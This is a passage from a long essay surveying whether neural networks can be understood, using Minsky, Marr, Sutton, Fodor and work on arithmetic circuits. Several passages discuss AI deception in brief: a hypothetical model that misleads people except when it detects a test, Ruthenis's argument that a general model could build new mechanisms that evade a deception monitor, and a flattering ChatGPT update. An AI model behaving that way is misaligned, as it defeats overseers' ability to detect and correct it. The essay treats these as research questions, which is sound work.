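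Minsky (1988) expected interaction in minds to be sparse. His *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, conjectured that as a commonsense reasoning system grows, the number of connections per processor approaches a fixed limit. Specialised groups of agents would represent things in different ways, so they could not directly use each other's inner workings. A managing agent would have to rely on summaries, since the details would overwhelm it. Minsky admitted he had no formal theory of when this holds. He also suspected, in the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind*, that much of the mind's power comes from the messy ways its agents cross-connect.

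He was also thinking of minds with separate agencies, and expected large, highly connected neural networks to do badly at several different kinds of task at once. Language models have proved him wrong about that. He also objected that such networks add numbers together, and nobody can recover the separate contributions from a sum. This is still a problem in transformers, because all the layers share one residual stream. Simon had a similar problem in economics. Most industries deal mainly with a few others, but nearly all of them sell to consumers, so he had to loosen his definition to allow for one part with strong links to most of the rest. A shared stream need not invalidate the count either, provided that each feature in it has few sources and few users.

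Researchers wouldn't have to study 50 million pairs by hand to find the links that matter. A computer could measure how strongly each pair interacts on a sample of inputs and leave only the strongest links for people to explain. But two parts that don't interact on ordinary inputs may interact strongly on a rare one.

Weak links can also add up. Suppose each part has ten strong links, and each of its other 9,989 links is a thousandth as strong. If the weak influences push in random directions, they mostly cancel, typically adding up to about a tenth of one strong link. If they all push in the same direction, they add up to about as much as the ten strong links combined. A researcher can probably ignore them when explaining typical behaviour, but has to show that they never line up when verifying a property on every input.

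### Harmless parts in dangerous combinations

Even a complete and accurate list of a model's mechanisms might not reveal that the model is dangerous. For example, one mechanism might estimate what a reader already believes, another might write persuasive text, and a third might detect when researchers are running a test. Each is useful and harmless by itself, but together they could make the model mislead people except when it is being tested. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* grants that any high-level behaviour could emerge from simple heuristics, and refers to an argument that properties such as alignment do not carry over from parts to the whole.

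Minsky answered a more general version of this worry in the section *Holes and Parts*. Each of a box's six boards blocks a mouse in one direction, and how the boards fit together explains why the mouse stays in. The holist in that section argues that no box can hold a mouse, because a mouse can walk away from any single board and so the six together can have no "mousetightness". The holist's mistake is to look for containment in the individual boards. Minsky likewise thought that a list of agents would not be enough to predict what Builder does, because one must also know how each agent interacts with its neighbours and how these interactions combine into the behaviour of the whole.

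Circuits meet at least part of this demand because they include the connections between features. A researcher who traced the circuit behind the misleading answers would find the connection from the test-recognising mechanism to the persuasive one, and that connection would be the evidence of danger. So the objection holds against a plan to inspect and approve parts one at a time, but not against a plan to study circuits.

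Size is a harder problem for the reply. A box has six boards, and Olah and colleagues often studied circuits with fewer than a dozen features, although they allowed for much larger ones. A harmful behaviour might involve thousands of features. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* describes three levels of success, each of which requires researchers to trace more of the model. At the lowest, they could explain a single run, which might use between a thousand and a million heuristics. At the next, they could explain how the model handles a whole class of inputs. At the highest, they would know every heuristic in the model and how all of them combine. Explaining one misleading answer requires only the lowest level, but ruling out dangerous combinations by this method alone requires the highest.

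Researchers could also begin with a danger and look for the parts it would require. Cosmides and Tooby recommend this approach for the brain, where they say finding one mechanism among many is like finding a needle in a haystack. They reasoned that trading favours can't survive evolution unless people detect cheats, then designed experiments to look for reasoning specialised for detecting them. Similarly, a model that misleads people only when nobody is checking must have some way to tell when somebody is. Researchers could search for that mechanism first and follow its links to other parts. This would be far less work than reading 10,000 parts, but they would find only the dangers they had thought of.

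## The case that there are too many mechanisms to understand

Some problems may have no explanation much shorter than their full solution. The vision researcher David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, contrasted these with Type 1 problems, which have a clean theory that sets out what to compute and why, separately from any program that does it. Marr's example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into pure tones. Engineers can compute it in several ways, including with beams of light, but all of them rest on the same mathematics, which only had to be worked out once.

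In a Type 2 problem, many processes act at once, and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr's candidate was predicting how a protein, a long chain of small molecules, folds into its final shape. Only a few of the possible interactions along the chain matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. Most interactions may be crucial at some stage, so a simplified theory will fail because it has to ignore some of them. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately, using a trained neural network rather than a short theory. That fits Marr's guess but doesn't confirm it. Marr warned that failing to find a clean theory doesn't show that none exists, and that the many small design decisions in a large working program can hide the key to one.

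Marr thought that problems lie on a spectrum between the two types. He suspected that no single theory explains how vision separates a figure from its background, because the task draws on many kinds of knowledge about images. But he expected researchers to work these out one by one, with each addition improving the result. This is a much milder difficulty than protein folding, because people can work through a long list of separate pieces if they have the time, but they can't understand a folding protein from a few of its interactions.

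Marr also described how a neat explanation can mislead. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics. The rule fitted most of the data, but Julesz found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same. Marr believed that a messy set of grouping processes produces the behaviour and that the rule only approximates the outcome. An interpretability researcher who finds a neat rule for a network's behaviour could be misled in the same way.

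### Simple methods and complex contents

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power. Sutton advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and to build in only the methods that can discover such things.

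In Sutton's view, then, the training program is short but the trained mind is complex, because it has to capture an endlessly complex world. Like the balloon example, this argument applies better to what a mind knows than to how it reasons. Symmetries also fit oddly on the list, since physicists value them for making the world simpler to describe.

Critics of interpretability sometimes cite Sutton's essay to argue that improvements based on human understanding will always lose to scale. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that understanding a network doesn't have to mean building human knowledge into it. For example, researchers studied how transformers track word positions and found methods that helped models handle far longer texts. Scaling up the old method would not have achieved this. Interpretability research can also make use of computing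 power. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposes in *On Optimism for Interpretability* to find a model's parts with automatic methods such as sparse autoencoders and to have language models sort and label them.

In Sutton's later "big world hypothesis", described in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its approximations. If this is true, a catalogue of the agent's mechanisms would keep going out of date. Most current language models are easier to study in this respect, because their weights stay fixed after training.

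In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording reached a similar position by looking at how far engineers can compress trained networks. They reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were hard to compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people couldn't read the compressed versions. Even networks that recognise handwritten digits, a standard beginner's exercise, were hard to convert into a readable form. A system that does many things should be even harder to compress, because it has to contain what each specialised system contains.

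Lillicrap and Kording also doubted that a description at a level between single neurons and overall behaviour would help. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. But each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They therefore thought that a short description might capture something simple, such as eye movements, but that nobody could build a working object-recognition system from one.

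However, a description can be useful without meeting that standard. It might explain how a network uses its knowledge of balloons without including that knowledge. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of networks used to study vision, considers such shorter descriptions possible. Only certain sets of weights let a network perform well, and those sets may share properties that researchers could state briefly. The review accepts that the training data are not compact, but questions whether an account of how vision works must include all of ImageNet.

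Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might yet find a readable description of a trained network, or prove that none exists. In the meantime, they recommended studying how networks learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues pursue a mathematical theory of training, modeled on physics, that would predict coarse quantities such as how a network's error falls as the network grows. They leave the meaning of what a network has learned mostly to interpretability researchers, because meaning is hard to express mathematically, and they challenge doubters to write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels. So even a complete theory of this kind might not be enough to predict what a particular model will do.

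### Forecasting the weather without tracing molecules

If a network has too many mechanisms to trace, researchers could study its large-scale patterns instead. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recommend this in their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak, non-linear links. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

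Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph fills less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If such an explanation were adequate, they argue, developers could probably replace the model with something far simpler. A summary also leaves out unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie.

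It is unreasonable to expect one paragraph to explain a whole model. A team can work with a library of explanations, and the explanation of a single answer can be short even when the model is enormous. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because Julesz's rule failed on such cases, and a longer library helps only if researchers know which cases they have left out.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from past interpretability research. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that drove a network's decision, but in a 2020 study they barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset, but responded to quite different kinds in another. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components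 behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but these components explained the behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly.

These results are strong evidence against the tools but weaker evidence against the idea that networks have readable parts, because a method whose pictures hardly depend on the weights would fail on any network, however simple. Still, Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, concedes that the field had no success story in safety by August 2025. When an update that year made ChatGPT extremely flattering to its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and its developers corrected it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit that caused the flattery.

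Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. In a simple version, researchers record a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it answers dishonestly. They treat the average difference between the two sets as a direction that represents honesty. They can then measure how far new activations point in that direction, or add the direction to the activations to change the model's answers. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest and more resistant to attack. They add that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than how they are organised.

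Circuit researchers would call such a direction a feature, so the two approaches partly study the same things. Representation engineering saves a great deal of effort by not tracing what produces the feature or what uses it. But researchers still have to choose which concepts to look for, and a change that works in their tests may work for a different reason than they think.

Defenders of interpretability reply that scientists already partly understand other complex systems. Goodfire compares networks with living things and argues that networks should be easier to understand, since researchers can record every activation and repeat experiments at will. They can also change one number and hold everything else fixed, which no biologist can do with a brain. But measuring everything doesn't reduce the number of mechanisms, so this reply depends on automating much of the work.

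*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to an earlier critic, concedes that a complete understanding down to the neuron is neither likely nor desirable. Its argument assumes that different scales are largely independent, an idea close to Herbert Simon's near-decomposability. An engineer can check whether a bridge will stand without studying the crystals in its steel, because these affect the structure only through a few large-scale quantities such as strain. Similarly, only a handful of high-level behaviours may be active at each word a model writes. If deception is one of them, a monitor could check for it at every word with little compute. The post presents this as a "plausible myth" and does not give it better than even odds.

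Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has also given up hope of a full account. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda said that moderately reliable detection of deceptive AI would be very valuable, but that nobody should expect certainty from interpretability. Wiblin said that if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%.

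### How long is the tail?

How quickly that unexplained share shrinks depends on how often a model needs its rarer mechanisms. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a way to estimate this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why the average error of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, although particular abilities can appear suddenly. They suppose that a model's knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, called quanta, and that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first. The frequencies follow a power law, falling steeply at first and then ever more slowly. Each new quantum causes a small jump in ability, and the average over many jumps looks smooth.

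Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles, each of which asks whether three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law. Networks with more data or more weights solved more of the puzzles, roughly from most to least frequent. They learned each puzzle abruptly, while the average error across puzzles fell smoothly. The explanation can therefore work when the data have the right structure, but in this test the researchers had built that structure in.

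The same assumptions allow a calculation about interpretability. Suppose a model needs its *k*th most common mechanism in a share of cases proportional to 1/*k*¹⁺ᵃ, and each case needs only one mechanism. Researchers explain the mechanisms in order, starting with the most common. After *n* of them, the unexplained share is the sum of all the later terms, which is close to the area under the curve:

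∫ₙ^∞ *k*⁻⁽¹⁺ᵃ⁾ d*k* = *n*⁻ᵃ / *a*

The unexplained share therefore falls as *n*⁻ᵃ. To halve it, researchers must multiply *n* by 2^(1/*a*), which means 4 times as many mechanisms if *a* is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many if *a* is 0.1. The following figures are an illustration, not a finding about any real model, and assume an endless list of mechanisms.

| Exponent *a* | Cases unexplained after 10,000 mechanisms | Total mechanisms needed to halve that share |
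|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 38% | about 10 million |

If each mechanism took an hour to explain, a team of fifty could explain 40,000 in about five months but would need almost a century to explain ten million.

A real model has room for only a limited number of mechanisms, so the task is less hopeless. If *a* is 0.1 but the model has only a million mechanisms, understanding 10,000 of them leaves about 18% of cases unexplained, and halving that share requires understanding about eight times as many. If the model has a billion, halving the unexplained share requires about 66 times as many. Training data also limit the number of mechanisms. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds on the same theory, assumes that repeating a text during training adds no new rare skills, so a model can learn only as many as its distinct data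 support.

Nobody knows the exponent for a large language model. Michaud and colleagues measured how error fell with size in the Pythia models, a family of language models trained on the same text. Six of the models fit a curve with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest did not. If the list of mechanisms were endless, this exponent would mean that halving the unexplained share takes about 4,200 times as many mechanisms.

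Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 words or word fragments that the smallest model predicted well, and grouped together those whose predictions would have improved if the same weights were adjusted. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. From the sizes of the groups, they estimated an exponent of about 0.24, which gives a factor of 18. But they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. An exponent of 0.44 gives a factor of about 5, and 0.04 gives more than 30 million.

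The quanta theory may also be wrong. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares it with rival models of how networks acquire skills, and finds that it predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast error falls with longer training. Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate units. Jamie Simon and colleagues, including Michaud, report that no theory can yet reliably predict these exponents in realistic settings.

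Even if the units exist, most predictions seem to need several of them. In the Pythia models, the prediction of a typical word improved at several model sizes, not all at once. A prediction that depends on more mechanisms is harder to explain fully. If it depends on ten, and researchers have an independent 90% chance of understanding each one, they will understand all ten only about 35% of the time.

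Averages can hide these gaps. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, discusses a Goodfire experiment in which removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raised a model's error by only 2.9%. A small set of neurons apparently accounts for most of the model's performance on the texts tested. testingthewaters wants the same methods applied to nonsense, malicious requests and patterns the model has to learn on the spot, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

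### Long lists that people can read

A long tail of mechanisms, like a phone book, takes a long time to read in full, but its length doesn't make any one entry hard to read. Lillicrap and Kording treat a compact description as necessary for understanding, at least so far. That may be true of understanding a whole system, but people often need to know only one part. A computer can also check a whole phone book for, say, numbers that are too long, because it can judge each entry separately.

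Michaud and colleagues find their theory hopeful because, if it is right, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta, which researchers might then translate into something like computer code. They compare the quanta with Minsky's mindless agents. Whether the list would be readable depends on how separate the quanta are. The theory assumes that models learn them independently, though Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some may depend on others.

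Factual knowledge in language models resembles a list of entries in some ways. Nanda told Wiblin that the early layers act roughly like a database, in which the phrase "Eiffel Tower" brings up "Paris" for later layers to use. Researchers can locate one entry without first understanding the rest of the model's knowledge. For example, they ask a model which sport Babe Ruth played, and replace the activations in one part of the network with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant fact.

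Changing one entry in a network can change the answer to a question about another, which wouldn't happen in a phone book. Researchers altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when they asked for directions to the tower, it described a train journey to Rome. But later work found that if a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. Nanda's explanation is that such an edit can leave the old entry in place and add a much stronger one that overrides it. He suspects the same of methods meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge, a use that Hendrycks and Hiscott list among the successes of representation engineering. The Obama answer came from an artificial edit, so it doesn't show that entries learned in training interfere with each other as badly.

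## The case that general reasoning is the part that resists analysis

Jerry Fodor thought that people could understand the specialised parts of a mind but not its general part. If he was right, the collection view is more favourable to interpretability than the compact-core view. Fodor made the argument in the 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* and summarised it in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), which a journal published with replies from other researchers.

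### Modules with their own databases

People blink when an old friend suddenly jabs a finger towards their eye, even if they are certain the friend would never hurt them. The reflex has no access to what they know about the friend. A chess move, by contrast, depends on what the player believes about the position and the opponent, and on whether the player wants to win.

Fodor argued that perception, like a blink, can be unaffected by what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Seeing the lines is more than a reflex because it takes a good deal of calculation, but that calculation does not use the measurement.

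Fodor described a module as a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use only that database and its current input, even if other parts of the mind hold relevant information. Fodor called this property informational encapsulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists eight other typical features of Fodor's modules, including speed and a narrow subject matter, but treats encapsulation as more or less essential.

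Encapsulation helps animals because they need to see a predator even when they are hoping for a meal. It also helps psychologists, who can study vision without a theory of everything else a person believes. A module behaves in isolation much as it does in ordinary life, and Fodor thought that science succeeds only where it can find such parts.

### Why belief is different

Fodor held that no module could form beliefs. He used science as his model of how beliefs are formed, because scientists form theirs in public, and he pointed to two properties of scientific reasoning.

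He called one of them isotropy, meaning that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if someone found a way to connect them. In the nineteenth century, physicists' estimates of the sun's age bore on biology because they seemed to leave too little time for evolution.

He called the other property "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It means that how much support a belief has depends on the whole system of beliefs around it, so nobody can judge that support by examining the belief alone. Two theories of the stars might make the same testable predictions, yet one might deserve more confidence because it is simpler or requires fewer changes to the rest of science.

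A system that can consult only its own database can't reason in either way, so Fodor concluded that belief formation isn't modular. He then proposed, half in jest, a "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science": the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had two reasons. Neuroscientists were unlikely to find dedicated brain areas for a process that draws on everything, a prediction that brain studies can test. Psychologists would also find no simple subsystems to study separately. In terms of Herbert Simon's example, general reasoning is a building with no inner walls, and this unity makes it intractable, whereas a modular mind would be tractable.

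Researchers may have followed this advice. Murphy (2019) notes in *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science* that much of the work after Fodor's book focused on the modules.

### How global is thinking?

In a reply printed with Fodor's summary, the psychologist Sam Glucksberg objected that researchers had made good progress on memory and chess, neither of which is modular. He added that they had come to understand colour vision better by discovering that context, past experience and even beliefs affect the colours people see. Another reply warned that some of this progress might be an illusion, because an experimenter who sets a narrow task has already decided which facts are relevant, and that may be the hardest part of thinking. Similarly, a circuit that researchers find using prompts of one fixed form may reveal little about how a model picks out what matters when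 the prompt could be about anything.

Clark Glymour doubted that scientists reason as globally as Fodor supposed, since astrophysicists don't cite facts about plants. He thought people begin with general strategies and learn to apply them within separate fields, which they can reconnect if two fields conflict. They can also keep their beliefs consistent across fields through local checks. If a new theory of particles agrees with quantum theory, and quantum theory agrees with chemistry, nobody has to compare the new theory with pharmacology. In *Too little and too latent* (1985), John Morton objected more bluntly that he could not find in his own beliefs the integrity that Fodor seemed to find in his.

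Fodor's argument shows that any belief can matter to any other, but Glymour's examples show that few usually do. Glymour's point may be enough to explain a typical conclusion, but verification also has to cover the rare case where a remote fact changes the answer.

Defenders of "massive modularity" go further than Glymour and hold that the mind consists entirely of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends this view with a weaker kind of encapsulation, in which modules can use some outside information while they work, but not all of it, whereas Fodor's can use none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the mind computes, that its computations must finish in a reasonable time, and that they could not do so if they had access to everything.

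According to the encyclopedia, this argument confuses the information a system can access with the information it uses. A student with a library card can borrow any of a million books and still finish an essay after reading five. To reason quickly, a system must consult only a little information each time, but it can still have access to the rest. And even if every system in the mind had limited access to information, it wouldn't follow that they were all modules.

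In his reply, Carruthers also gives up much of what made modules attractive to researchers. His modules can share parts and draw on outside information, so anyone who studies one in isolation has to know what it would have drawn on. The mind could be modular in this sense and still be very hard to analyze.

Fodor also objected that massive modularity needs something to send each problem to the right module, and that a system able to do this for every subject is not itself specialised. H. Clark Barrett, an evolutionary anthropologist, answered by comparing modules to enzymes, each of which acts only on molecules that fit it. Perceptual systems could put their results into a shared workspace where each module would respond only to results of the right type, so no central router would be needed. Such a workspace would help interpretability, because researchers could see much of what passes between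 modules by watching one place. There is some evidence of one in Anthropic's language model Claude.

### An algorithm that builds its own mechanisms

AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis makes a related argument about AI in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis believes that general intelligence is a distinct algorithm, which a system either has or lacks, and offers two analogies, both involving simple rules. The first is Turing completeness, which is all or nothing. A Turing-complete system can run any program, given enough memory and time, while a system that falls just short cannot. The second is handling uncertainty, which can take only one form because a few reasonable demands on how to do it lead to a single set of rules, those of probability theory.

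The analogies show that a sharp threshold is possible, but they are weak evidence that intelligence has one. Ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades without becoming intelligent.

According to Ruthenis, the algorithm generates heuristics, so in an unfamiliar environment it soon produces rules for doing well there, without much trial and error. It also accepts any goal, which John Wentworth hopes to exploit by replacing the goal. But Ruthenis thinks the same flexibility would defeat "weak" interpretability tools, which rely on a fixed list of mechanisms. Such a tool might find the mechanism a model uses for deception and raise an alarm whenever it is active. A generally intelligent model could build a new mechanism that does the same job in a roundabout way, without setting off the alarm. Deleting the original mechanism would fail for the same reason.

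The tools might also seem to work until it was too late. The general algorithm could start out weak, with little computing power and few occasions to act, while older heuristics produced nearly all of the model's behaviour. Researchers could then ignore the algorithm and still get good results, but only until it became dominant. Ruthenis sees promise in "strong" interpretability, which would target the general algorithm itself, but expects it to be difficult. This position is more hopeful than Fodor's because it allows that people might understand the core.

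Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 had no such core. If a prompt states that the made-up variable "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, a model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that variable. Ruthenis suggests that the model fills in a ready-made template for variables, which sits below more abstract templates for solving equations and doing mathematics. A large enough stock of templates would pass almost any test that a general algorithm would, so, as Ruthenis accepts, behaviour alone can rarely distinguish the two. Researchers would have to look inside the model.

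New mechanisms may be easier to find than Ruthenis fears. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it runs, so any mechanism it builds during that time has to exist in its activations or in the text it writes. The fixed weights also have to be able to use the mechanism, which limits the forms it can take. Researchers who knew those forms would have a chance of finding it. They would still have to work out its purpose, which a monitor for one known feature can't do.

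### A short rule with wide effects

A process can draw on everything a mind believes and still follow a very short rule. Bayes's theorem, the rule in probability theory for updating beliefs, is one line long:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose a detective puts the odds that the gardener committed a burglary at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The burglar's footprint matches the gardener's boots, which the detective believes one villager in twenty owns. The match is 20 times as likely if the gardener is guilty, so the odds become 20 to 4, a probability of 83%. Then the detective learns that half the village bought the same boots in a sale. The match is now only twice as likely if the gardener is guilty, so the odds should be 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

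This is an example of isotropy, because a fact about a shop changed a conclusion about a crime. A complete explanation of the detective's suspicion would include the footprint, but also beliefs about boots, shops and much else, with no obvious place to stop. Yet anyone can learn the rule in a few minutes. Solomonoff induction is even more global, but its definition has only three steps.

So a process can be global without being mysterious. But to predict what someone will do, an observer needs to know the person's beliefs as well as the rule, and those beliefs take a long description. Two detectives who follow Bayes's theorem may arrest different people because only one has heard about the sale.

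The rule alone supports some guarantees. Whatever else the detective believes, evidence that is more likely if a claim is true than if it is false will raise the probability of that claim, unless the probability is already 0 or 1. But the rule alone can't guarantee that the detective will never arrest an innocent person, because that depends on what the detective believes. Many properties that matter in AI safety, such as never misleading a user, also depend on what the model believes.

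A usable reasoner can't apply the rule in full either. A hundred yes-or-no claims can be true or false in about 10³⁰ combinations, and a complete set of beliefs gives each combination a probability. If each claim depends directly on at most three others, 800 numbers are enough, since each claim needs one for each of the eight true-or-false combinations of those three. A remote fact can still affect a conclusion through a chain of links, so beliefs can be both isotropic, as Fodor said, and mostly local, as Glymour said. But even with sparse links, working out the consequences can take far too long. A real mind therefore needs shortcuts, and the core stays short only if a few general shortcuts are enough.

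### Where the four positions part

The table gives each position in a simple form. Many people hold a milder version, or combine answers from different columns.

| | Readable core | Readable parts | Too many parts | Core that resists analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do networks learn? | One short algorithm and a store of knowledge | Many simple mechanisms | Many mechanisms, most of them rarely used | A general algorithm that builds new mechanisms |
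| Do the parts separate? | The core separates from the knowledge | Yes, with few links between them | Not enough to study them one by one | Specialised parts do, general reasoning doesn't |
| Is there a general core? | Yes | Not a single one | No | Yes |
| How long must a guarantee be? | Short, if it concerns only the core | In proportion to the parts and their links | Too long to be practical | Long, because conduct depends on all the model's beliefs |
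| Is full understanding necessary? | No, only of the core and its goal | Not for one answer, but perhaps to rule out every danger | No, large-scale patterns have to do | The core is essential, and a list of mechanisms can't replace it |

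## Do networks learn short algorithms or collections of rules?

The four positions differ on what networks learn, a question researchers have examined most closely in arithmetic. Addition has a short algorithm that children learn at school. A network that adds correctly might have learned that algorithm, a different one, or many separate rules.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

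By then the network was turning numbers into angles. Addition modulo 7, where 3 + 6 = 2, shows how this works:

1. Divide a circle into seven steps of about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6 degrees.
2. Add the two angles. The result is 462.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 102.9 degrees.
3. Compare the result with the angle of each possible answer. The number 2 sits at 102.9 degrees, so it matches.

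The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Apart from a constant multiplying each cosine, it gives a possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* modulo *p* this score:

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

Here *k* is the number of times the numbers wrap around the circle. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the scores are:

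| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| *k* = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single value of *k* already gives the right answer the highest score, but modulo 113 the best wrong answer would score 0.998 to the right answer's 1, and a little noise could reverse their order. Adding cosines with different values of *k* widens the gap. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

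The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the error, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. When they instead edited the neurons' output, removing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than random guessing.

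This is strong evidence that a network can learn a short algorithm that people can read. But the network was small and performed a single task, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. Anyone can also verify its accuracy without understanding it, by trying all 12,769 input pairs. Small transformers are still useful for studying proofs that avoid such exhaustive checks.

### A different algorithm for the same task

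Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock algorithm. A version whose attention could not vary with the input learned a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all make 4, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 2 to 8. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The sums 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. With only one circle left in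 place, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

In the Pizza algorithm, the right answer's score shrinks as the two numbers get closer to opposite points on the circle, whereas in the Clock algorithm it doesn't depend on the distance between them. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

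They then varied the strength of attention and the width of the network. Strong attention favoured the Clock algorithm, which requires multiplication, an operation attention can perform. Weaker attention or a wider network favoured the Pizza algorithm. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unexplained.

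*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the choice of frequencies by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various solutions are versions of one more abstract algorithm. If so, researchers could learn that algorithm once but would still have to work out how each network implements it.

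### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models with 6 billion to 70 billion weights on short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced activations with those from a different problem to see which parts of the model changed the answer. In the main model, Llama3-8B, the circuit made up of these parts accounted for 96% of performance on problems the model could solve. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers produced most of the circuit's performance.

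Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Suppose another neuron raises the score of every number ending in 8, and a third does the same for every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 is raised by all three, so it gets the highest score, although no single neuron has calculated it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule.

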